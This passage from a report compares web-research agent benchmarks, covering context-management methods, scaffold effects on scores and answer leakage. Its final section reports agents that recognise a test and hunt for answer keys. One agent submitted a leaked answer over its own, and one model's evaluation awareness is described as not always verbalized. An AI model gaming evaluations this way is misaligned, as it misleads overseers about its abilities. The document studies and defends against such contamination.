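The methods described so far follow hand-written rules. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead trained a second, smaller model to manage the agent's context, leaving the agent itself unchanged. Before each step, this manager can rewrite, merge or delete any message in the context. During training, it was rewarded when the agent's final answer was right, and received an additional reward when a search found a document with the evidence. The researchers trained a separate manager for each of four agents and tested them on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

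| Agent | Plain ReAct loop | With its manager | Average context after management |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6% | 35.3% | 7,000 tokens |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8% | 36.7% | 5,200 tokens |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.6% | 36.2% | 3,400 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8% | 26.2% | 1,900 tokens |

The weaker an agent was in a plain loop, the more its manager compressed. The managers for GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Max left raw results in place for a while and then compressed several at once, while those for the other two agents compressed after nearly every step. Yi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between fidelity and reliability, in which a longer context preserves more detail but each agent can handle only so much before its reasoning suffers. The pattern is only suggestive, because there were four agents and two of them performed almost equally well in the plain loop.

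The managers had no instructions about what to record, but in successful runs they often kept a compact list of the question's requirements, the current leads, the candidates already ruled out and the queries that had failed. This was especially useful for Kimi-K2, which repeated itself in 43% of its tool-use steps. With a manager, it went from 14 points behind GLM-4.5-Air to one point ahead.

An untrained manager lowered the average score from 24.2% to 22.0%, so adding a second model was not enough to improve results. The training questions were different from the test questions but came from the same benchmark and document collection, so some of the gain may come from learning how to search that collection. The trained managers also helped other agents in 23 of 28 combinations.

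Another approach is to leave the decision to the agent. *Traverse* (2026) gives the agent a tool that saves a structured memory and resets the context, and reports the agent's token use after every call so that it can plan ahead. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *ACM*, provide one tool that summarizes old turns and stores the originals, and another that searches the stored text. *QRAE* (2026) instead uses a separate filter that keeps some retrieved passages in the context and sets the others aside, without rewriting any of them. The filter can bring passages back if the search changes direction.

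Li and colleagues' two tools for managing context raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 57.0% in a plain loop to 63.5% without any training. A larger model from the same family then marked where the smaller one should and shouldn't have compressed its context, and training on those marks raised the score to 72.7%. GPT-5.5 had the same tools but almost never used them, so a capable model doesn't necessarily manage its context unprompted.

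### Whether the gain belongs to the model

There is a good case for crediting the model with the higher score. Discarding everything gives it no new facts, no hints and no better search engine. DeepSeek-V3.2 answers 58.0% of the questions with resets and 43.5% without, and it found all of those answers itself. On this view, the 14.5-point difference is an elicitation gap, meaning that the score from the plain loop understates what the model can do.

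But a reset also makes up for a model's failure to abandon a bad lead. A good researcher who had spent 20 searches on Lil Durk would eventually drop him without a reset. Similarly, models that can already ignore old clutter gain less from masking, and Qwen3.6-35B gained less than Qwen3.5-35B. Running a benchmark with resets therefore hides a difference between models that will matter to anyone who uses them in a plain loop.

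Part of the gain also comes from extra tool calls, which context management roughly doubled or tripled in Xia and colleagues' BrowseComp tests. For comparison, they used the same number of calls on independent runs in a plain loop, dropped the runs in which the model gave up or had doubts, and took a majority vote among the rest. The best context management method still did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, so extra searching doesn't account for all of its advantage there. On xbench-DeepSearch, where models gave up less often, the plain loop matched or beat it.

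Training a model to manage its own context can move that skill from the scaffold into the model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on some BrowseComp-Plus questions and tested it on others, where it scored 9.2 points higher than the untrained model with the same tools. On DeepSearchQA, which was not part of the training, it gained 2.0 points, so much of what it learned may be specific to BrowseComp-Plus.

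GLM-5's developers list BrowseComp scores for six models with and without context management. At least some of the scores come from other developers' tests, and GLM-5's "without" score is the one that includes masking.

| | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 62.0% | 75.9% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 74.9% | 14.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.0% | 67.5% | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 67.6% | 16.2 |
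| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8% | 59.2% | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 57.8% | 20.8 |

The order is almost the same in both columns, so either one gives a reasonable ranking of these six models, but comparing a score in one column with a score in the other can reverse the order. Gemini 3 Pro with context management beats GLM-4.7 without it by 7 points, but GLM-4.7 leads by 14 when neither has it and by 8 when both do. Published tables mix the two kinds of score. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists scores of 51.4% and 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 next to a single score of 54.9% for GPT-5, and marks only the 67.6% as using context management. DeepSeek-V3.2 is about 13 points ahead of GPT-5 by its higher score and 3.5 points behind by its lower score.

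## Experiments that change the whole scaffold

Retrievers, prompts, budgets and context rules each affect scores, and choosing a scaffold sets them all at once. Few experiments have run several complete scaffolds with several models on the same web research questions. The most detailed one for GAIA is Starace's study from June 2026. Starace preregistered it, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before the runs began.

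### Three scaffolds and five models

The first scaffold is a plain ReAct loop with the default GAIA prompt from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software. The second divides the work among three roles, all played by the same model. A planner writes a short list of steps, an actor carries them out with tools and submits an answer, and a rater either accepts the answer or rejects it with a reason, after which the planner revises the plan. In the third scaffold, a planner without tools writes a detailed plan, and an executor follows it from a fresh prompt. This scaffold has no checking step.

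Starace ran each scaffold with Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (listed from strongest to weakest), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each combination of scaffold and model had three attempts at each of GAIA's 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 validation questions, for a total of 6,255 planned runs. Starace had planned to turn reasoning on but left it off for all models after pilot runs showed that its cost was hard to predict. This limits how far the results apply to normal use, because a model that reasons before it acts already does some planning, so a separate planner may help it less.

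Starace made four predictions:

- On Level 1, at least one model's scores would differ by 10 points or more between scaffolds.
- Stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.
- The three-role scaffold would beat the ReAct loop on Level 2 but not on Level 1.
- Planning first would help most on questions that come with files to read.

### The 28-point gap

These scores exclude 314 runs, all with Claude models, that ended in a technical error. The last column is the best score minus the worst, in points.

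| | ReAct loop | Planner, actor, rater | Planner, executor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, Level 1 | 45.9% | 48.3% | 23.4% | 25 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Level 1 | 66.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% | 13 |
| Opus 4.7, Level 1 | 83.0% | 80.7% | 83.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Level 1 | 78.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5, Level 1 | 81.1% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 4 |
| Haiku 4.5, Level 2 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 |
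| Sonnet 4.6, Level 2 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 |
| Opus 4.7, Level 2 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Level 2 | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5, Level 2 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

Opus 4.7 has the largest gap, scoring 56% on Level 2 in the ReAct loop and 84% with the three roles. The ranking also changes with the scaffold. On Level 2, GPT-5.5 comes first in the ReAct loop, Opus 4.7 with the three roles, and Gemini with the planner and executor.

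Haiku's 25-point gap on Level 1 confirms the first prediction. The second prediction failed because, although the gap shrinks from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus on Level 1, Opus has the largest gap of all on Level 2. The third prediction held only in part. On Level 2, the three roles beat the ReAct loop by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models, but the advantages for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were small enough to be due to chance.

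The fourth prediction also failed, but the test was weak. Only 16 questions came with documents, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly in the ReAct loop, so planning could not improve their scores on those. Haiku did badly on document questions at both levels with the planner and executor.

The gap column makes small effects look more reliable than they are, because the best score minus the worst can never be negative. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points have error ranges that exclude zero, but no two of its scaffolds differ by more than chance could explain.

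### Different tools and missing runs

The original plan was to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but the ReAct loop had a browser, while the other two had a text editor and a search tool that used each provider's native search where available. The 28 points therefore reflect both how the work was organized and which tools were available, as Starace acknowledges.

The scores suggest that the tools mattered a lot. On Level 2, the two structured scaffolds, which share their tools but organize the work differently, beat the ReAct loop by 28 and 27 points for Opus and by 22 and 19 for Sonnet. Either better search or planning, which both structured scaffolds also include, would produce this pattern, so the scores don't establish that the tools were responsible. The same uncertainty affects Starace's conclusion that the advantage of the three-role scaffold depends on the model family. The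 Claude models may simply have been worse with the browser, or gained more from their native search.

The other problem is that 348 of the 6,255 planned runs did not finish, all of them with Claude models. In 314 cases, Anthropic's page-opening tool returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library did not recognize. Starace traced this to context management. The tool would not open a page if the scaffold had deleted the earlier tool calls that contained the page's address.

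A few other runs ended when Anthropic's content filter blocked a question about Michael Jackson's lyrics and, for Sonnet, the question about legal rules with "witnesses" in their titles.

Opus lost 43 of its 258 Level 2 runs to the page-opening error when it used the three roles, and none in the ReAct loop. If all 43 count as wrong, its score with the three roles is 69.8%, which is 14 points above its ReAct score. If all 43 count as right, the score is 86.4% and the lead is 31 points. Leaving them out gives a lead of 28 points, close to the top of that range. That estimate is probably too high, because the lost runs are long ones, and long runs tend to be on hard questions. If Opus had answered the lost runs correctly as often as it did in the ReAct loop, the lead would be about 23 points.

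The figure that sets the error aside is better for comparing ways of organizing the work, while the figure that includes it is better for someone who would deploy the scaffold exactly as tested. Opus's first attempts alone would give a cleaner estimate, because the error occurred only in its second and third attempts, but the published tables don't give accuracy by attempt.

### Comparing the two structured scaffolds

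The fairest comparison is between the two scaffolds with identical tools. The table shows the planner and executor's score minus the three-role score, in points, with 95% ranges. It excludes the 314 runs.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | −25.0 (−35.1 to −15.1) | −26.2 (−35.8 to −16.8) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 (−6.4 to 7.8) | −3.5 (−11.6 to 4.3) |
| Opus 4.7 | +2.9 (−1.7 to 7.9) | −1.3 (−6.6 to 3.5) |
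| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.3 (−7.5 to 10.7) | +10.9 (3.5 to 18.6) |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 (−5.7 to 6.3) | +4.3 (−0.8 to 8.9) |

For Opus, the 28-point effect shrinks to about one point. Only Haiku at both levels and Gemini at Level 2 show a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. This is still true if failed runs count as wrong, although the Opus result on Level 1 then changes the most, from about 3 points in favour of the planner and executor to about 6 points in favour of the three roles.

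Starace's first prediction still holds in this comparison, because Haiku's Level 1 scores differ by 25 points even with the same tools. The second fits these results better than it fit those of the full experiment. The choice between these two scaffolds greatly affects the weakest Claude model's scores and hardly affects those of the other two Claude models, roughly as Starace expected. Gemini is the exception, a strong model with an 11-point difference on the harder questions. The evidence that the strongest Claude model depends most on its scaffold comes entirely from the ReAct runs.

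Bad plans may explain why Haiku's score fell so sharply with only a planner and an executor. With three roles, the rater can reject an answer and the planner can try again, but with two, the executor can't send back a poor plan. The number of tool calls doesn't explain the difference. On Level 1, Haiku averaged 5.7 calls with three roles and 4.2 with two, compared with 22.6 in the ReAct loop.

### Fewer calls, but not always lower costs

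Averaged over the five models, a Level 2 run took 22.0 tool calls and 151 seconds in the ReAct loop, 8.8 calls and 115 seconds with the three roles, and 6.4 calls and 93 seconds with the planner and executor. Some of the difference must again be due to the tools, since a browser often needs several calls to do what a single search does.

Starace also found that runs with a tool error were more likely to end in a correct answer with the structured scaffolds. The average rates were 57% with three roles, 51% with the planner and executor, and 38% in the ReAct loop. These averages give every model equal weight, even though Haiku had only one such run with the three-role scaffold, which succeeded. Pooling the runs gives 53%, 63% and 42%, so both structured scaffolds still do better than the ReAct loop, but the planner and executor now has the highest rate.

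The estimated cost per correct answer on Level 2 counts the spending on failed runs as well.

| | ReAct loop | Planner, actor, rater | Planner, executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $0.83 | $0.65 | $0.52 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $0.82 | $1.20 | $1.01 |
| Opus 4.7 | $0.57 | $0.86 | $0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.49 | $0.41 | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.51 | $0.51 | $0.29 |

Gemini with the planner and executor was the cheapest and most accurate combination. For Opus, the structured scaffolds cost more per correct answer even though they made fewer calls and got more questions right. Opus processed about 314,000 tokens per run in both the ReAct loop and the three-role scaffold, but in the ReAct loop nearly all of them were reread text, which is cheaper. The three-role scaffold stored about 59,000 tokens of new text per run for rereading, compared with 17,000 in the ReAct loop, probably because each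 role needs its own prompt.

Haiku has the lowest price per token in the study, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini cost less per correct answer in every scaffold. All these figures come from token counts and list prices. They may leave out some of the providers' charges for native search, which would make the structured scaffolds look cheaper than they are.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Starace's study covers one benchmark in depth, while the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers nine, in web navigation, coding, science and customer service. It reports 21,730 runs of nine models, which cost about $40,000 in total. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

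The project's website has since added GAIA results from its own general-purpose scaffold to those from Open Deep Research, a scaffold built for research questions. Nine combinations of model and reasoning setting have scores from both scaffolds. The scores come from the leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page, and its pages on *DeepSeek R1* and *GPT-4.1 (April 2025)* identify the scaffolds for those two models. For Opus 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sonnet 3.7 without extra reasoning, the scaffold behind each score is inferred from the order in which *HF Open Deep Research* lists the models.

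| | General-purpose scaffold | Open Deep Research | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, high reasoning | 64.2% | 35.8% | +28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56.4% | 37.0% | +19.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% | 19.4% | +13.3 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 58.2% | 47.9% | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | 28.5% | +7.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.3% | 24.8% | +5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | 50.3% | −0.6 |
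| o4-mini, high reasoning | 54.5% | 55.8% | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% | 57.6% | −27.3 |

The general-purpose scaffold scored higher in 6 of the 9 pairs. Elsewhere on the leaderboard, specialized scaffolds scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the task is to reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a set of coding tasks.

Switching from the general-purpose scaffold to Open Deep Research lowered Claude Sonnet 3.7's score with high reasoning by 28 points and raised Claude Opus 4's score without high reasoning by 27. The Opus 4 gain calls for caution, because the model scored only 30.3% in the general-purpose scaffold, compared with 64.8% with high reasoning. A reasoning allowance of 4,096 tokens seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Each configuration was run only once, so a technical fault could have lowered the 30.3% score.

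A scaffold can also lower a score by contradicting the benchmark's instructions. The instructions for AssistantBench, another set of web research tasks, tell the model to return nothing if it can't find the answer. The scaffold's instructions told the model to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then explained why they were not answering, and the scoring program counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

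### More reasoning, same or lower scores

The leaderboard project also tested whether more reasoning effort helps by running four models at a lower and a higher setting. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract states that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 comparisons include ties.

If reasoning effort made no difference, a little over half of the comparisons should come out equal or lower with more effort, and 21 of 36 (58%) did. The result is good evidence that more reasoning didn't reliably help, but only weak evidence that it did harm. The high setting for the Claude models was again only 4,096 tokens, so the finding may not apply to current models, which reason at much greater length.

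On GAIA, the effect of extra reasoning seems to vary with the scaffold. It raised Sonnet 3.7's score by 8 points in the general-purpose scaffold and lowered it by 1 in Open Deep Research. It lowered o4-mini's score by 4 points in the general-purpose scaffold and raised it by 8 in Open Deep Research. With 165 questions and one run each, differences of this size could be due to chance.

### The claim that scaffolds matter more than models

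Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks, when the models are of similar strength. They conclude that a score can't support a comparison between models unless the scaffold is disclosed.

They reason that a better model may make fewer mistakes, but whether and how soon it detects one depends on what the scaffold shows it. They also point to public results in coding. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code. Outside web research and coding, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a scaffold that carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with one that preserves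 its reasoning between requests.

In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks, twice each. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history in the context and never retries a failed tool call. The improved scaffold compresses the history and retries failed calls. The full scaffold also checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
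|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, and changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. To summarize this, Zhang and colleagues use variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If $B(M,H)$ is the score of model $M$ in scaffold $H$, their ratio is

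$$R = \frac{\text{average over models of } \operatorname{Var}_H[B(M,H)]}{\text{average over scaffolds of } \operatorname{Var}_M[B(M,H)]}.$$

An $R$ above 1 means that scores vary more between scaffolds than between models. Here the two averages are 18.48 and 2.37, so $R$ is 7.8.

That number depends heavily on which models and scaffolds were compared. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard, and built three scaffolds meant to range from poor to good. These choices made a high ratio likely. They don't claim that 7.8 applies generally, and they exclude cases where one model is far stronger than the others.

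Starace's Level 2 scores show how far the selection can move the ratio. The "flagships" here are Opus 4.7, Gemini and GPT-5.5.

| Scores included | $R$ |
|---|---|
| Five models, three scaffolds | 0.3 |
| Five models, the two structured scaffolds | 0.1 |
| Three flagships, three scaffolds | 2.5 |
| Three flagships, the two structured scaffolds | 1.5 |
| Three flagships, three scaffolds, with the 314 failed runs counted as wrong | 0.5 |

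The model matters far more than the scaffold when the comparison includes Haiku. Among the three flagships alone, the scaffold matters more, but counting the failed Claude runs as wrong reverses that result. The thesis holds up reasonably well within its stated limits, but "scaffolds matter more than models" can't be a general fact about web research, because the same experiment can support or contradict it depending on which models are compared and how failed runs are scored.

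### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

According to Starace, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that changing the scaffold could shift scores a great deal and made a model's exact score harder to predict, but the ranking of the models stayed stable. The study covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

Zhang and colleagues, in contrast, found that the order of two models reversed in six of nine possible comparisons between scaffolds. These reversals are weak evidence, because chance alone would reverse the order about half the time if the three models were equally good. Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold is a single task out of 200 attempts.

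The two findings can both be right, because a ranking that covers a wide range of models can stay nearly the same while close competitors swap places. In Starace's results, for example, Sonnet comes fourth and Haiku fifth in all three scaffolds and at both levels, while the top three places change. Someone could therefore rely on any of the three scaffolds to choose between Opus and Haiku, but not to choose between Opus and Gemini.

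Rankings look less stable in the GAIA pairs from the leaderboard. The rank correlation between the two scaffolds is 0.14, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Most of the disagreement comes from Opus 4's suspicious score. Without that model, the correlation is 0.55, which is still low for models whose scores range from below 20% to above 60%.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger experiment on a different type of work. It ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, such as updating business records and repairing software. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest in six of the scaffolds and second in the other, while Kimi K3 ranged from third in OpenCode to ninth in Claude Code. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, had a gap of 39 points, partly because it kept calling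 tools that one of the scaffolds didn't have.

Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. This agrees with Starace's second prediction and with the comparison between Starace's two structured scaffolds. But it holds only for scores that give partial credit. The share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed in full still ranged from 23% to 32% across scaffolds. Each combination ran only once per task, so some of that range is noise.

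### Similar accuracy at very different cost

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found much smaller differences in accuracy. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 coding tasks. Within each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. However, token use per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

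With 50 tasks, a difference of 8 points is only four tasks, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect on accuracy and is weak evidence against the larger gaps in other experiments. A 40-fold difference in tokens is much harder to attribute to chance, and Vats and Golev also found that each scaffold tended to fail in its own way with both models. OpenHands runs, for example, tended to fail at checking their work or to hit the turn limit, while OpenCode runs tended to idle until time ran out.

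Yao and colleagues likewise found that a more expensive scaffold can do worse. GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 25% of the tasks in the Nanobot scaffold, at $0.95 per task, and 31% in the OpenClaw scaffold, at $0.32 per task. Nanobot averaged 38 requests to the model per task, compared with 11 for OpenClaw. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model from the same family, the scaffolds made about 10 and 8 requests, so a scaffold's cost also depends on the model it uses.

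## Leaked answers and models that recognise the test

In any scaffold, a model can also score points without doing the research, because the answers to many benchmark questions are on the web. They appear in the original dataset, in copies of it and in papers about the benchmark. *LiveBrowseComp*, for example, prints the WorkTime question next to its answer. A model could benefit from that in three ways:

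- It remembers the answer because its developer trained it on the paper or a copy of the question.
- It searches for the clues, and the search engine happens to return the paper.
- It notices how artificial the clues are, suspects a test, and goes looking for the answers.

Search-time contamination occurs when a model finds benchmark questions or answers on the web during a test, whether by chance or by looking for them.

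### Answers in memory

In April 2026 Anthropic estimated how many BrowseComp answers Claude Mythos Preview had memorized. Without tools or a separate thinking stage, the model answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of its responses ran to more than 5,000 tokens and worked through the possibilities systematically, which seems more like deduction than recall. Among shorter responses, 15.1% of answers were correct, and Anthropic considers this a better upper bound on memorization. The true figure could still be higher, since a model might fail to recall an answer unprompted but recognize it in a list of search results.

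A memorized answer raises the score only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong. If a model has memorized a share $m$ of the answers and would have found a share $s$ of those by searching anyway, its score is too high by

$$m(1-s).$$

With $m = 0.151$ and $s = 0.85$, that is 2.3 points. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with tools and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%. A difference in what the two models had memorized could explain part of this 3.2-point gap.

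Memory may also make a model look more efficient, because confirming a remembered answer takes fewer searches than finding a new one. Mythos Preview used about 226,000 tokens per question, compared with 1.11 million for Opus 4.6, although their token limits also differed. *LiveBrowseComp* found a cluster of BrowseComp questions that models finished in very few turns. This cluster largely disappeared on the paper's own, more recent questions.

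### Answers met during a search

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam and two other question sets. They logged every source each agent retrieved, and counted a question as contaminated if one of the sources was a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address.

On Humanity's Last Exam, each of the three agents found pages containing the answers to 80 to 86 of the 2,500 questions, or 3.2% to 3.4%. The pages were copies of the benchmark that other users had uploaded. In one run, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one in the copy, and submitted the one in the copy.

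The agents did better on the contaminated questions than on the rest, by more than 10 points for one agent and 20 for another. Those questions could have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the copies on Hugging Face raised the score on the whole exam by about half a point.

Half a point is small compared with the effect of a scaffold, but that figure covers only one website. The check also misses copies under other names and flags any Hugging Face address containing "hle", even within a word such as "athletes".

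Han and colleagues looked for leaks elsewhere by limiting the search to pages from before the exam's release. Scores were lower than with unrestricted search, especially for Perplexity's deep research agent, so newer pages had helped. Those pages may have included exam questions, ordinary new research, or both. The date filter was also imperfect because many pages don't supply the dates it relied on.

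Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in these tests. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, a better page reader could have raised their scores by exposing more of the leaked answers.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaks across the whole web, using six sets of medical questions. Exam-preparation sites and forums have copied many of these questions for years. A language model judged whether each page an agent opened gave away the answer.

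The amount of leakage varied widely by benchmark and by agent. Tongyi-DeepResearch found leaked answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark, but to only 3% of those in MedQA and 2% of a sample from Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. If Wang and colleagues counted leaks the same way for both agents, Gemini's rate on MedQA was about 20 times as high.

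On MedMCQA, Tongyi-DeepResearch correctly answered 97.5% of one group of 324 questions with leaked answers. It correctly answered 84.4% of the questions for which its searches returned addresses linked to benchmarks or exam sites but no leaked question or answer. If the two groups were equally hard, and the other leaked answers helped as much, leaks added about 3 points to the total score. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% across their tests.

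### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

In March 2026 Anthropic corrected two BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detector flagged answers that the model had reached through what Anthropic calls "unintended solutions". The percentages of flagged answers in this table are calculated from the counts.

| | Several agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 11 | 3 |
| Share of 1,266 questions | 0.87% | 0.24% |
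| Correction | Blocked the leaks and ran the questions again | Marked the answers wrong |
| Correct answers lost | 3 | 3 |
| Score before | 86.81% | 83.97% |
| Score after | 86.57% | 83.73% |

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model identified the benchmark and obtained its answer key in two of the 1,266 tasks. In both cases the model went looking for the answers, unlike in the accidental finds that Han and colleagues studied. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's log review had already found agents searching for a benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task.

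Finding an answer key takes search skill and gives a correct answer, but that skill doesn't help with the work the score is supposed to predict, because a customer's question has no answer key.

A team of agents sends more queries than one agent, which gives it more chances to come across a leak, but the evidence that teams have a higher rate is thin. If teams and single agents had the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. The counts also may not be comparable. Anthropic describes the three single-agent cases as ones that its first detector had missed, but doesn't say whether it had also missed the eleven team cases.

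Both scores fell by the same 0.24 points only because Anthropic corrected them in different ways. If it had marked all eleven team answers wrong, as it did with the single agent's three, the team's score would have fallen to 85.9%, and its lead over the single agent would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8.

### What the small correction establishes

The leaks Anthropic found made little difference to the score. Eight of the eleven team answers were still correct after Anthropic removed the leaks, so the model evidently didn't need the leak for most of them. The correction is also much smaller than the 3 to 5 points that a team of agents can add.

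The correction doesn't show how many leaks the detector missed. Less than three weeks earlier, another improvement to Anthropic's detection had revealed three more cases on Humanity's Last Exam, lowering Opus 4.6's score there from 53.1% to 53.0%. Wang and colleagues' detector found 83.3% of the cases that people had identified in one dataset, probably ten out of twelve. That figure doesn't apply directly to BrowseComp, where the leaks may be harder to spot.

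Leaks would add a full point to the BrowseComp score only if the detector had missed more than three-quarters of them, which seems unlikely. One point is about 13 questions, and three of the eleven flagged answers turned out wrong on the second run. At that rate, it would take about 46 leaked answers to raise the score by a point. This estimate rests on only eleven cases, assumes that the missed ones are similar, and doesn't account for the second run giving the model another chance to answer.

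A leaked answer is usually visible in the trajectory, which includes the page that the tool returned. It is harder to tell whether the model was looking for the leak. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's awareness of being evaluated as "significant, and not always verbalized". It also describes the model's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. A reviewer may therefore be unable to tell why a model opened a page containing the answer.

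Recognising a test could also raise a model's score without any leak. BrowseComp questions all have answers, so a model that recognises one may keep searching for longer. A check for leaked answers would not detect this advantage.

The correction also leaves out memorized answers, which could affect the score more than the flagged answers do. Anthropic's upper bound on memorization for Mythos Preview was 15.1%, while the flagged answers for Opus 4.6 made up less than 1% of the questions.

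### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Against memorized answers | Against answers found in a search | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | No effect | Stops known addresses | Hides legitimate pages too |
| Transcript review | Little effect | Catches what the reviewer notices | Takes time and requires full trajectories |
| Private questions | Work while they stay secret | Work while they stay secret | Outsiders can't check the questions |
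| Fresh questions | Work until models train on them | Work until someone posts the answers | People must keep writing new ones |
| Fixed document collection | No effect | Works if the collection contains no leaks | Less like the real web |

The Anthropic blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam shows how widely answers can spread. Its 27 patterns cover all of Hugging Face, several study-help sites, the exam's own paper and individual social media posts. Anthropic could only block sources that someone had already found, so a new copy at another address would get through. The list also blocks pages unrelated to the exam. It matches parts of addresses, so the pattern for Hugging Face's short address, "hf.co", would also block any ".com" site whose name ends in "hf".

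Removing easily searched questions before release does not solve the problem. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page for *Humanity's Last Exam*, in April 2025 the company picked out questions that a model answered correctly only with search, and people then removed those that were easy to find. When Han and colleagues at Scale AI ran their tests in May and June, the agents found copies of the exam itself.

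Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the transcript of every Opus 4.6 run on Humanity's Last Exam with search. People checked the runs it flagged and marked the answer wrong where they confirmed a leak. This can make the score too low, since a model may be able to answer a leaked question without the leak, as the BrowseComp reruns show.

Outsiders can do their own review only if the tester publishes the trajectories, but these contain the questions and often the answers. Han and colleagues released theirs so that others could check the results, as did Wang and colleagues. Each release puts more benchmark material on the web for later models to find.

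Restricting downloads may not be enough to keep questions private. Humanity's Last Exam had restricted access on Hugging Face, but users who obtained it uploaded open copies. Some also removed the canary string, a marker that lets developers recognize benchmark data and exclude it from training. A fully private benchmark avoids such copies, but outsiders can't check it for faulty questions like those in BrowseComp. Running the test also sends the questions to the model's provider and parts of them to a search engine, unless the tester runs both the model and the search engine.

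Fresh questions take a lot of human work. Three people tried to solve each draft question in *LiveBrowseComp*, and the team dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Three others checked the evidence, and another person reviewed their findings. The team also had to confirm that the question depended on a recent fact.

The team then posted the finished questions on Hugging Face. By December 2026 the facts behind them are more than six months old, and a developer could have trained a new model on the questions and answers. A new model's score is therefore weaker evidence of searching than the original scores were. Replacing the questions would restore the protection, but the new ones might be easier or harder, which would make scores from different editions difficult to compare.

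A fixed document collection keeps the model away from answers leaked on the live web, but it can't remove what the model already knows, as the BrowseComp-Plus scores without search showed.

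## Designing a comparison that isolates the model

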